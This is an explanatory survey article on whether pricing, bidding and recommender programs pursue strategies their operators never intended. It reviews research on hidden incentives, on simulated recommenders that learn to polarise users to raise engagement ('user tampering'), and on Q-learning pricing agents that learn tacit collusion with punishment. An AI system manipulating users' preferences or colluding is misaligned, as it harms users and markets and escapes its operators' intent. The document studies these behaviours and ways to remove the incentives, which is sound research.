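# Unintended AI influence on digital networks: the semi-autonomous agents hypothesis and the evidence for it

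## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it needs

The semi-autonomous agents hypothesis is that some programs acting on digital markets and platforms with little human direction pursue strategies their operators neither wrote nor intended. These programs include those that set prices in online shops, bid for advertising space, rank news and videos or, more recently, use a large language model to carry out tasks on the web. An operator is the person or firm that deploys a program and sets its task.

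Suppose a retailer installs a pricing program and sets it to maximise profit, without specifying how. After months of trial and error, the program charges high prices and responds to any price cut by a competitor with a sharp cut of its own, so the competitor soon stops cutting prices. Or suppose a video site sets its recommender to maximise clicks, and the recommender comes to favour misleading titles. In both cases people chose the goal and left the means to the software. The dispute is over whether to describe those means as an accident, a strategy, or the conduct of something that deserves to be called an agent.

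The name is a convenient label, not an established term in any field that studies such software. The press uses "semi-autonomous" loosely; Axios, in *The bot population bomb* (2026), applied it to chatbots that can act inside digital systems. The closest academic idea is probably Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman's argument that some digital platforms are autonomous, goal-driven agents. Their agent is the whole platform, with its human users as working parts, whereas the hypothesis is about the programs that run on the platform.

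### Three claims of rising strength

People who discuss the subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

1. The outcome claim: automated systems cause outcomes that their operators did not intend.
2. The strategy claim: some of these systems follow contingent strategies that their operators did not intend.
3. The agent claim: some of these systems are autonomous agents, with aims of their own.

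The outcome claim is easy to satisfy, because an unintended outcome is any result the operator did not want or foresee, whatever produced it. A bug can produce one, and so can many simple programs that react in the same way. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites work by Palensky and Dietrich on electricity grids, where automated systems responded to the same signals at the same time and so amplified the peaks in demand. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) gives flash crashes, in which market prices collapse within minutes, as a clear case of unintended consequences from interacting algorithms. Both cases can be explained without supposing that the programs had a strategy.

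Assessing the strategy claim requires looking at the system's policy, which is the written or learned rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A contingent strategy is a policy that reacts to what other parties do in a way that changes their incentives, whereas a fixed rule does not react to them. For example, a program that matches every price cut within the hour removes most of the reason for cutting prices. But if the retailer wrote the price-matching rule by hand, the strategy is contingent and fully intended, so it does not support the claim.

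An autonomous agent pursues an aim across changing circumstances and beyond its operator's instructions. A contingent strategy, by contrast, can be very narrow. It may work against one competitor in one market and fail as soon as either changes.

### Objectives, learning and feedback

An objective is the quantity a system is built or trained to increase, such as clicks or profit. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) point out that the designer selects the objective and keeps it fixed, while the system's model of its surroundings may come from hand design, experiments on users or machine learning. They note that any of these methods can produce a highly effective rule of thumb by chance, which the system then exploits. The rule may also be hard for a human to interpret. A system could therefore follow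 a strategy nobody chose, and an operator who knows the objective exactly may know almost nothing about the policy.

The kind of learning that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those followed by more reward. How far ahead it looks depends on a discount factor, usually written γ, a number from 0 up to 1. The system acts to raise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

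where r₀ is the immediate reward and the later terms are the rewards of later steps. With γ at 0 everything after the first term vanishes, and the system is myopic: it counts only the immediate reward of an action and ignores its later effects. A myopic recommender will show the misleading title that draws a click today even if the viewer abandons the site next week. One with a high γ could pass up a click now in exchange for more viewing later.

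In a feedback loop, a system's actions change the conditions it responds to next, including the data it learns from. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes the standard example, in which recommenders give popular items more exposure, making them even more popular at the expense of niche content. This is a positive loop because each turn strengthens the next. Burr and colleagues also describe a negative loop, in which a search engine satisfies the user by answering the query, which ends the exchange. A positive loop can change an audience's habits substantially even if the program driving it optimizes only for the next click.

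Three types of system recur in the evidence, and they differ in what they can see and do.

| System | What it observes | What it chooses | Typical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The user's past clicks and viewing, location, time of day | Which items to show, and in what order | Clicks, watch time, purchases |
| Automated bidder | The advertising slot on offer, past wins and costs, the remaining budget | How much to bid | The value of clicks or sales, less what the advertising cost |
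| Pricing program | Its own sales, costs and stock, and often competitors' prices | The price | Profit or revenue |

The bidder interacts with a second automated system, which runs the auction. According to Burr and colleagues, while a user's page loads, Google's advertising network combines each advertiser's bid with an estimate of how likely that user is to click. Bidders and pricing programs often act on other programs, which may be learning at the same time, whereas a recommender acts mainly on people.

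### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and tacit collusion

Much of the evidence comes from pricing and relies on a few economic ideas, which an invented example can make exact. In this example, two shops sell similar goods and have no costs. The number of units each shop sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price.

If each shop sets the price that is most profitable for it given the other's price, both end up charging 4 and earning 32. Neither shop can then gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, or Nash price, after the mathematician John Nash. If a single owner ran both shops, the most profitable price would be 6, called the monopoly price, and each shop would earn 36. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive, which here means any price above 4.

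If one shop charges 6, the other earns the most by charging 4.5, which brings it 40.5 and leaves its rival with 27. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without any agreement because each expects a price cut to bring punishment. Suppose that after any cut both shops charge 4 from then on. The shop that cut its price gains 4.5 once and loses 4 in every later period, so the cut is worthwhile only if the shop cares little about the future. The high price holds when the discount factor γ is at least 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53. A myopic seller ignores later losses, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. If two myopic programs both charge 6, something other than that threat must explain it.

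The same example shows why evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. Suppose an investigator finds two pricing programs, each told only to maximise profit, both charging 6. If neither firm wanted or foresaw this, the outcome claim holds. But the price alone does not show whether the programs' strategies are contingent, because they could also charge 6 if they stopped learning too early or shared a mistaken estimate of demand. The investigator can check with a deviation test, which forces one program down to 4.5 for a period and measures how the other responds. If the other stays at 6, it follows a fixed rule, and a rival could undercut it for ever. If it drops to 4 and makes the cut unprofitable, its strategy is contingent.

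Even a clear punishment does not settle whether the system is an agent, because a table that lists a next price for every pair of last prices can carry out the whole scheme. If the operator capped the price at 5, the table could not reach the same profit another way, such as by adding a delivery charge. A system that did so, against its instructions and in a setting it had not been trained in, would be much stronger evidence of agency.

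### Two academic framings

Burr and colleagues treat recommenders and similar programs as goal-driven agents whose reward depends on what a human user does. The program picks an action, the user responds, the response both reveals something about the user and fixes the program's reward, and the cycle repeats. Formally, a program in state sᵢ chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

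EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) U(a, sⱼ),

where P is the probability that the action leads to state sⱼ and U is the value of that result. They describe the user with the same formula, which lets them sort the ways a program can influence someone by the part of the formula it touches. Coercion restricts the user's available actions, as when a site will not let anyone skip an advertisement. Deception, such as clickbait, misleads the user about what an option is worth. Persuasion covers both trading, where the program offers something the user values in return for the click, and nudging, where it plays on predictable biases. Over longer periods the program may also alter the user's own P or U, that is, their beliefs or their wants. The authors list these as second-order effects, which can arise unintentionally.

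This framing explains why steering might appear without anyone having asked for it. If reward depends on clicks, whatever produces clicks is reinforced, and the program receives no information about why a user clicked. Burr and colleagues observe that technical writers often conflate maximising clicks with maximising relevance to the user, although the two need not coincide. The framing cannot settle the agent claim, though, because by its definition a program is autonomous if it makes decisions towards some goal, so a recommender with a click objective qualifies as soon as it is switched on.

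Rahwan and colleagues instead propose studying machines from outside, much as biologists study animals. They do so partly because firms keep their code and training data secret, so the public can often observe only a system's inputs and outputs. Even if firms published everything, source code might predict behaviour poorly, because behaviour also depends on the data, on the other parties and on an environment that the algorithm itself may be changing. One example they give of behaviour acquired through experience is a reinforcement-learning trading algorithm that seeks long-term profit and can learn peculiar short-term strategies from its own past actions and the market's response to them.

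Rahwan and colleagues borrow four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. For a pricing program, the questions would be what triggers a price change (mechanism), how the program acquired this behaviour (development), why the behaviour persists (function) and what earlier designs the program descends from (evolution). Function offers a rival explanation for patterns that look purposeful. They suggest that sites which do not optimise for engagement may lose out to those that do, or go out of business. Competition among firms could therefore fill the web with attention-holding software, even if no program had developed a strategy for holding attention.

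Observation from outside can establish that a policy is contingent, but not whether the operator intended it. Evidence of the operator's intent comes from instructions, design documents and testimony.

### What "semi-autonomous" means

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent, let alone an autonomous one. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* uses the textbook sense, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment, acts in it towards a goal and gets feedback from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Scientific American that his field has viewed all systems as agents for decades. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* sets a much stricter standard of forethought, intentionality and self-reflection, and denies that current machines meet it. The agent claim needs the intermediate meaning given above because it would be trivially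 true in the textbook sense and false by definition in the Institute's.

The term "semi-autonomous" has a more usable standard. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a five-level scale based on how much control the AI model has over how a program runs.

| Level | What the model controls | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow of the program | The human |
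| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | The human decides how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | The human decides what is done, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | The human decides what functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | The system |

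They call a system fully autonomous if it can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints, and semi-autonomous if it retains some level of human control. The three middle levels best fit the definition of semi-autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also has five levels but defines them by the user's role.

The scale measures how much control a system has been given, which is a poor guide to whether anyone intended its strategy. A pricing program that outputs one number a day, which fixed code then posts to a website, sits at or near the bottom but could still have learned to punish competitors. A multi-step agent that books travel sits much higher and may do exactly what its user asked.

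Recommenders show a similar mismatch. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates a video recommender trained to maximise watch time as high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, by which he means initiating actions without an outside prompt. The recommender selects videos without supervision, but it does nothing until a user arrives. Crook says these are rough estimates, and they depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the same recommender also decided when to send notifications, it would score higher on autonomy even though its objective had not changed.

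## Theory: when an objective rewards a strategy nobody chose

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change its users so they become more predictable, because a platform can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff quotes the passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones do.

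Russell's claim is a prediction about what training will produce, and it holds only if three conditions are met. The system's recommendations must change what users click on later. The changed users must click more than they otherwise would have. Something in the training must also connect those later clicks to the earlier recommendation, or it cannot favour that recommendation. Most of the theory is about how this connection could arise, including in systems that do not plan.

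### A two-topic example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item a day, about either topic A or topic B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.6, whatever they have seen before. They click on B with probability 0.5 the first time they see it and 0.9 every time after that. Over two days, the system can show AA, AB, BA or BB.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
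| A | B | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| B | A | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| B | B | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

A myopic system shows A on the first day because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and it shows A again on the second day because the choice is the same. A system that plans ahead shows B on both days, despite the worse first day, if its discount factor γ is above one third, because 0.5 + 0.9γ is then greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ.

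The user in this example becomes both more predictable and more profitable, but one can happen without the other. If seeing B lowered the probability of a click to 0.1, the user would be just as predictable and the system would gain nothing. A misleading title may get a click today and leave the viewer harder to predict tomorrow. Micah Carroll, who has modelled such systems, writes in a comment collected in *All of micahcarroll's Comments + Replies* that recommenders will not necessarily try to make people more predictable. Russell's argument therefore works best for a system rewarded for accurate predictions, because a system rewarded for clicks benefits from predictability only when it brings more clicks.

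Suppose a firm has two versions of the recommender, one that always shows A and one that always shows B. Neither version plans ahead or responds to the user. The firm gives each version its own group of users for 30 days and keeps the one with more clicks. Always-A earns 18 clicks per user. Always-B earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.9 on each of the other 29, for a total of 26.6. The firm keeps always-B, so the selection has favoured changing the user, even though neither version planned to and the firm may have looked only at the totals. Always-A would have won a one-day trial, so a firm could introduce an incentive to change users by running longer trials, for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

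zdgroff's main objection is that people are hard to change, so noise and the larger gains from serving existing tastes would swamp any benefit. Selection over many users weakens the objection about noise. In the example, roughly 80 users per version are enough to tell the two apart after two days. A gain one hundredth of the size would need about 820,000 users per version, which a large platform has. The objection about existing tastes is harder to answer. If seeing B raised the probability of a click only to 0.65, always-A would still win a two-day trial, although always-B would win over 30 days, by 19.35 clicks to 18. A small change in taste therefore gives always-B the advantage only if the change lasts and the trial is long enough to measure its effect.

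### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this problem and proposed a way to test for it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or who its users are, for instance by driving away the people it predicts badly. The shift need not be harmful. An effective collision alarm also changes its own input data by reducing crashes.

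Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed and being pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-topic example, the incentive to show B is present throughout, but myopia hides it.

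They built two deliberately small problems, called unit tests, to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. For the current step alone, the best guess is zero for both. However, if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but removes the variance of the first number from the expected penalty on the next step. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

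The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step and loses 1 on the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which should make the agent consider only the current step and defect, so they count cooperation as failure.

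Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Adding an outer loop, a second process that selects or adjusts learners according to how well they perform, changed the results. The loop used was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at regular intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but one that has cooperated all along has a better reward at the end of the interval than one that has defected all along, so the loop copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the tests, and shorter intervals made failure more likely. The firm in the two-topic example does much the same when it compares versions and keeps the winner.

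Some learners failed even when the loop intervened after every step and so could not optimise over a longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so cooperation appears to increase its reward. In support, they report that Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0 and no outer loop. This happened only from a particular starting point, and without it the learner always came to defect. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but this kind of failure seems to occur only under narrow conditions.

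Their third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and it sped up the change in who used the service, which typically ended with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

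Greater accuracy might itself cause more drift, so the useful comparison is between equally accurate recommenders. In that comparison, the outer loop increased drift among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. This fits the idea that only fairly capable systems can exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues stress that the drift itself is an assumption of the simulation. The experiment tests only whether the training method adds to it.

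Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. It reduced unit-test failures to near the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners. It didn't help in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think the copies had diverged, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another.

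The two-topic example suggests a further reason. Suppose the firm randomly reassigns every user between the two versions each morning. On the second day, half of the people who get always-B have already seen B, so it gets an average of 0.7 clicks per user, against 0.6 for always-A. Over 30 days, always-B still gets more clicks, about 26.2 per user against 18. Swapping prevents a version from keeping the users it has changed, but this helps little when only one version can get more clicks from the change.

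### When a system has an incentive to control something

A causal influence diagram shows which variables affect which, and marks the ones that a system decides and the ones that count towards its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain how to read a system's possible incentives directly from such a diagram. For the two-topic example it has two branches:

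recommendation on day 1 → **click on day 1**

recommendation on day 1 → preferences on day 2 → **click on day 2**

The system is built to raise clicks, shown in bold. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. Here such a path runs through the user's preferences, so the incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. If people clicked on B with probability 0.5 however often they had seen it, the system would have no incentive to influence their preferences.

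When γ is 0, the click on day 2 no longer counts, so the lower path ends at preferences without reaching a reward, and the incentive disappears. But the firm's 30-day trial has its own diagram, where the decision is which version to keep and the reward is the total number of clicks. In that diagram, the path through preferences still reaches the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams, so inspecting only the recommender can miss an incentive in the process that selects it.

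### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to recommenders that do plan ahead. They first argue that the usual diagram omits the user's hidden interests. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for hidden interests, with an arrow into it from past recommendations and an arrow out of it to future clicks. These arrows form a path from recommendations to the reward through the user's opinions.

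They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of those opinions to increase long-term engagement, and they give a weaker and a stronger definition. In the weaker one, user tampering is learnable if the system can gain by influencing the hidden interests. In the stronger one, the system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. The stronger definition matters more for the hypothesis because it compares the learned policy with the one that would have emerged without the incentive.

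In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows one user 30 items, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources, and a "strong right" user starts with the reverse. The other users are two moderates and a centrist. Each time a partisan user sees an item from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles tends to rise, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's positions. They then trained a Q-learning system with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999 and a reward of 1 per click.

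For left-wing users the learned policy had three phases. In the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which identified the user as left-wing. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the simulation does not allow to polarise, got centrist articles. A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a constant click probability of 0.4 bring 12 clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise that probability to 0.75, they would bring 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 left-wing articles would bring 17.25, for a total of almost 18.

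The same pattern appeared with users who were not in the training data, and each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. They also built a simple alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that a much less manipulative policy was available. The comparison is slightly imperfect because about three of the ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, so the alternative also benefits from some polarisation.

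Unlike always-B, this policy responds to the individual user, and nobody wrote its three phases. That brings it closer to the strategy claim than anything a myopic recommender does, though it changes what people want rather than their incentives. The simulation strongly favours this result because it includes one way to change users, and that way works reliably. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the simulation provides little evidence of how tampering would look on a real platform.

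### Penalising the shift or removing the incentive

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let the system plan but penalise it for changing users' preferences in ways that depart from a few shifts they define as "safe". They take this approach because nobody can list every good and bad way for a person's tastes to change. They score the items users choose against three sets of preferences: those users have at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a recommender that picked at random, which stands in for having no recommender. A policy that satisfies users only by changing their preferences scores well on the first and badly on the other two.

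They tested this on simulated users whose choices become less random in certain regions of taste, which rewards a system for moving people there.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
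| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning system got more engagement than the myopic one by steering users to items that their earlier selves would not have valued. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalised systems' high totals are expected because Carroll and colleagues trained them on the same three scores. A firm would notice the first column, where the penalty cut the planning system's engagement by about 30 per cent, leaving it below that of the myopic system without a penalty.

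A real platform cannot observe preferences and would have to infer them from past choices. Carroll and colleagues tried this with a neural network trained on simulated histories. When they used its estimates both to train and to evaluate the planners, the unpenalised planner had an estimated total score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. The penalised planner had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two planners correctly, but for the unpenalised planner, which most needed checking, the estimate was more than twice the true score.

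Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and pursuing it, so the incentive in this model does not show that any deployed system pursues it. A real recommender may have too little data to learn the strategy, or it may get more clicks in other ways. Field studies would have to test whether real feeds change preferences.

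In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive rather than offset it with a penalty. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, and give political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action on the reward that do not pass through the delicate variable. The designer calculates it by working out what the later reward would be if that variable had developed as it would under a default action.

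Suppose preferences are the delicate variable in the two-topic example and showing A is the default. To evaluate showing B twice, the system must now calculate the second day's clicks as if the user had never seen B, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Showing A twice still gives 1.2, so the system shows A. But if the user discovers B somewhere else, the calculation starts from 0.9 and the system shows B. The system can therefore adapt to a change in taste, but its objective doesn't reward it for causing one.

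Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation with three versions of this objective. All three slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The drift continued because people in the simulation come to like whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations change their interests, and accurate ones change them faster. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case that fails this condition, in which the content a person finds most interesting today would also radicalise them, so a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend it.

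The method also depends on knowing how tastes would have developed without the system. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot in general identify the quantity they want to maximise beyond a single step, although a simulation can. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of what the user likes. Someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

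### Who is the optimiser?

People who accept this mathematics can still disagree about what is doing the optimising. Russell says it is the algorithm, which learns to modify the user's mind to raise its own reward. That description fits a planning system like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans trained, but it fits a myopic recommender much less well. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, though they also report a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, with notable work from YouTube and Meta.

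In the comments on zdgroff's post, reallyeli offers a simpler explanation than Russell's, which is that people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising algorithm shows it to them. On this account, users may become more extreme as a result, but that is not why the algorithm shows them the content. SamClarke replies that the deployed model is whichever one did best in training, so if changing users is a good way to do well, the model's intentions don't matter. In response, reallyeli proposes asking whether training would have selected the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable, and guesses that it would. This is nearly the same comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploitation, and it does not use the word "intention".

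SamClarke's reply treats the process that produces the algorithm as the optimiser, rather than the algorithm itself. The field of performative prediction studies one part of that process, in which a firm retrains a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to Grunberg and Modigliani, who asked in 1954 when a public prediction will come true even though publishing it may change what happens. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it generates gives the same model. According to the blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), the guarantee that retraining will reach such a point requires, among other things, that small changes in the model cause only small changes in how people respond.

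There may be more than one stable point, and the one a system reaches may not be a good one. In the two-topic example, a system that shows A earns 0.6 and keeps showing A. If a random trial shows the user B once, B earns 0.9 from then on, and even a myopic system will keep showing B. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on chance. Retraining can therefore reach a stable point at which the user has changed, even though no part of the process compared the alternatives. This makes the retraining loop a weaker optimiser than a firm that tests two versions side by side.

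Others attribute the optimisation to the firm. Franklin (2022) says in his slides that the changes in users' preferences are often unintended but benefit the system's owners, mainly by making users more predictable. In his account, the algorithms are making money by increasing the time people spend online, as their designers intended. The corresponding concept in performative prediction is performative power, which measures how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people its predictions are about. The survey discusses its possible use in antitrust investigations, which examine the firm's conduct.

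In a reply to Carroll, Nora Ammann suggests that whether an influence counts as a side effect or as something the system has an incentive to cause depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser. She agrees that present recommenders are myopic and attributes some of the pressure towards uniform tastes to the economic logic around them. The boundary matters for the semi-autonomous agents hypothesis. If a firm knows that always-B wins by changing people and keeps it for that reason, the strategy is intended. If the firm sees only the click totals, the change in its users is unintended, but always-B is still a fixed rule and supports only the outcome claim. In these models, only a system that itself plans ahead comes closer to the strategy claim.

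The users in all these simulations are passive, whereas more recent theory models users who plan ahead. In one game-theoretic model, a user whose impulses conflict with their longer-term interests chooses what to click based partly on how it will affect future recommendations. Users who look far enough ahead can align an engagement-maximising algorithm with their interests, but more short-sighted users end up aligned with the algorithm's objective instead. Users may need to look very far ahead, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, significantly reduces the foresight required.

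Other recent work extends the argument to finance, where trading on a forecast changes the price it predicts. The other side of the trade is often another model, and models trained on similar data may coordinate without anyone intending it.

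## Simulations of learning algorithms that set prices

Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that simulated learning programs competing as sellers kept prices above the competitive level. The effect was larger when the programs were myopic and had no memory. The threat of punishment cannot work under those conditions, so the high prices may simply have resulted from a failure to learn.

With that doubt in mind, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices. Much of the later debate is about how to interpret the results.

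### Two sellers and 3,375 estimates

In the main version of the simulation, two sellers each offer one product that costs 1 per unit to supply. Seller i sells the quantity

qᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/μ).

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, 2 is the quality of each product, and μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. The 1 stands for the option of buying neither. When a seller raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others buy nothing, and it loses them faster if μ is small. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the study, gives the competitive price in this market as 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 per period, and the monopoly price as 1.93, which earns each seller 0.338.

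In each period, the two programs simultaneously choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program bases its choice only on the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and a policy lists the price to charge after each pair.

The programs learn by Q-learning. For every situation and every price, a program keeps an estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges that price now and the best price it knows of from then on. This gives 3,375 estimates, which it revises one at a time:

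Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

In this rule, s is the situation, a is the price the program just charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the new situation. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any price a′ in the new situation. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The learning rate α, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, is 0.15 in the version that Calvano and colleagues study most closely.

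Suppose the estimate is 6.0, the program earns 0.32, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.2. The experience is worth 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.21, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.21, or about 6.03. Retaliation affects the estimates through the last term in the brackets. If a price cut earns more today but leads to a situation in which the rival charges very little, the estimates for that situation are low. After enough visits, the estimate for cutting the price falls too.

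A program would learn little about other prices if it always chose the one with the highest estimate, so in period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004. After 100,000 periods it still sets 67 per cent of its prices at random, and after a million periods less than 2 per cent. Calvano and colleagues treat learning as complete when the preferred price in all 225 situations has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how quickly the experimentation faded. The average for one setting in the middle of the range was 850,000 periods, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

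### How profitable the learned prices are

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues use an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

If each seller earns 0.32 on average, Δ is (0.32 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.85. The average Δ over 1,000 runs with the settings above was also about 0.85. When Calvano and colleagues varied α and β over 10,000 combinations, the average Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

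The index makes prices look closer to the monopoly level than they are, because profit changes little near its peak. If both sellers charge 1.78, the price is two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but Δ is about 0.87.

Two checks suggest that these profits depend on the ability to punish. When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to later losses, Δ fell to 0.16. It was also low when the programs had no memory. The coarse list of prices can by itself produce a Δ of about 0.12, so it could account for most of what remained. By contrast, Waltman and Kaymak had found the highest prices where punishment was impossible.

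The profits also persisted under many changes to the market. Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and it stayed at 0.70 or more when demand varied at random. The profits were hardest to sustain when one seller kept entering and leaving the market. Δ then fell below 0.60, and punishments became so mild that a price cut was often profitable.

### What happens after a forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most if its rival did not react. They then let both programs follow their learned policies.

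The rival responded by cutting its own price. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, it cut by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, which is still above the competitive price. Both prices then rose, in most cases returning to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The seller that cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. One would expect this overshoot from a punishment, but not from a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point.

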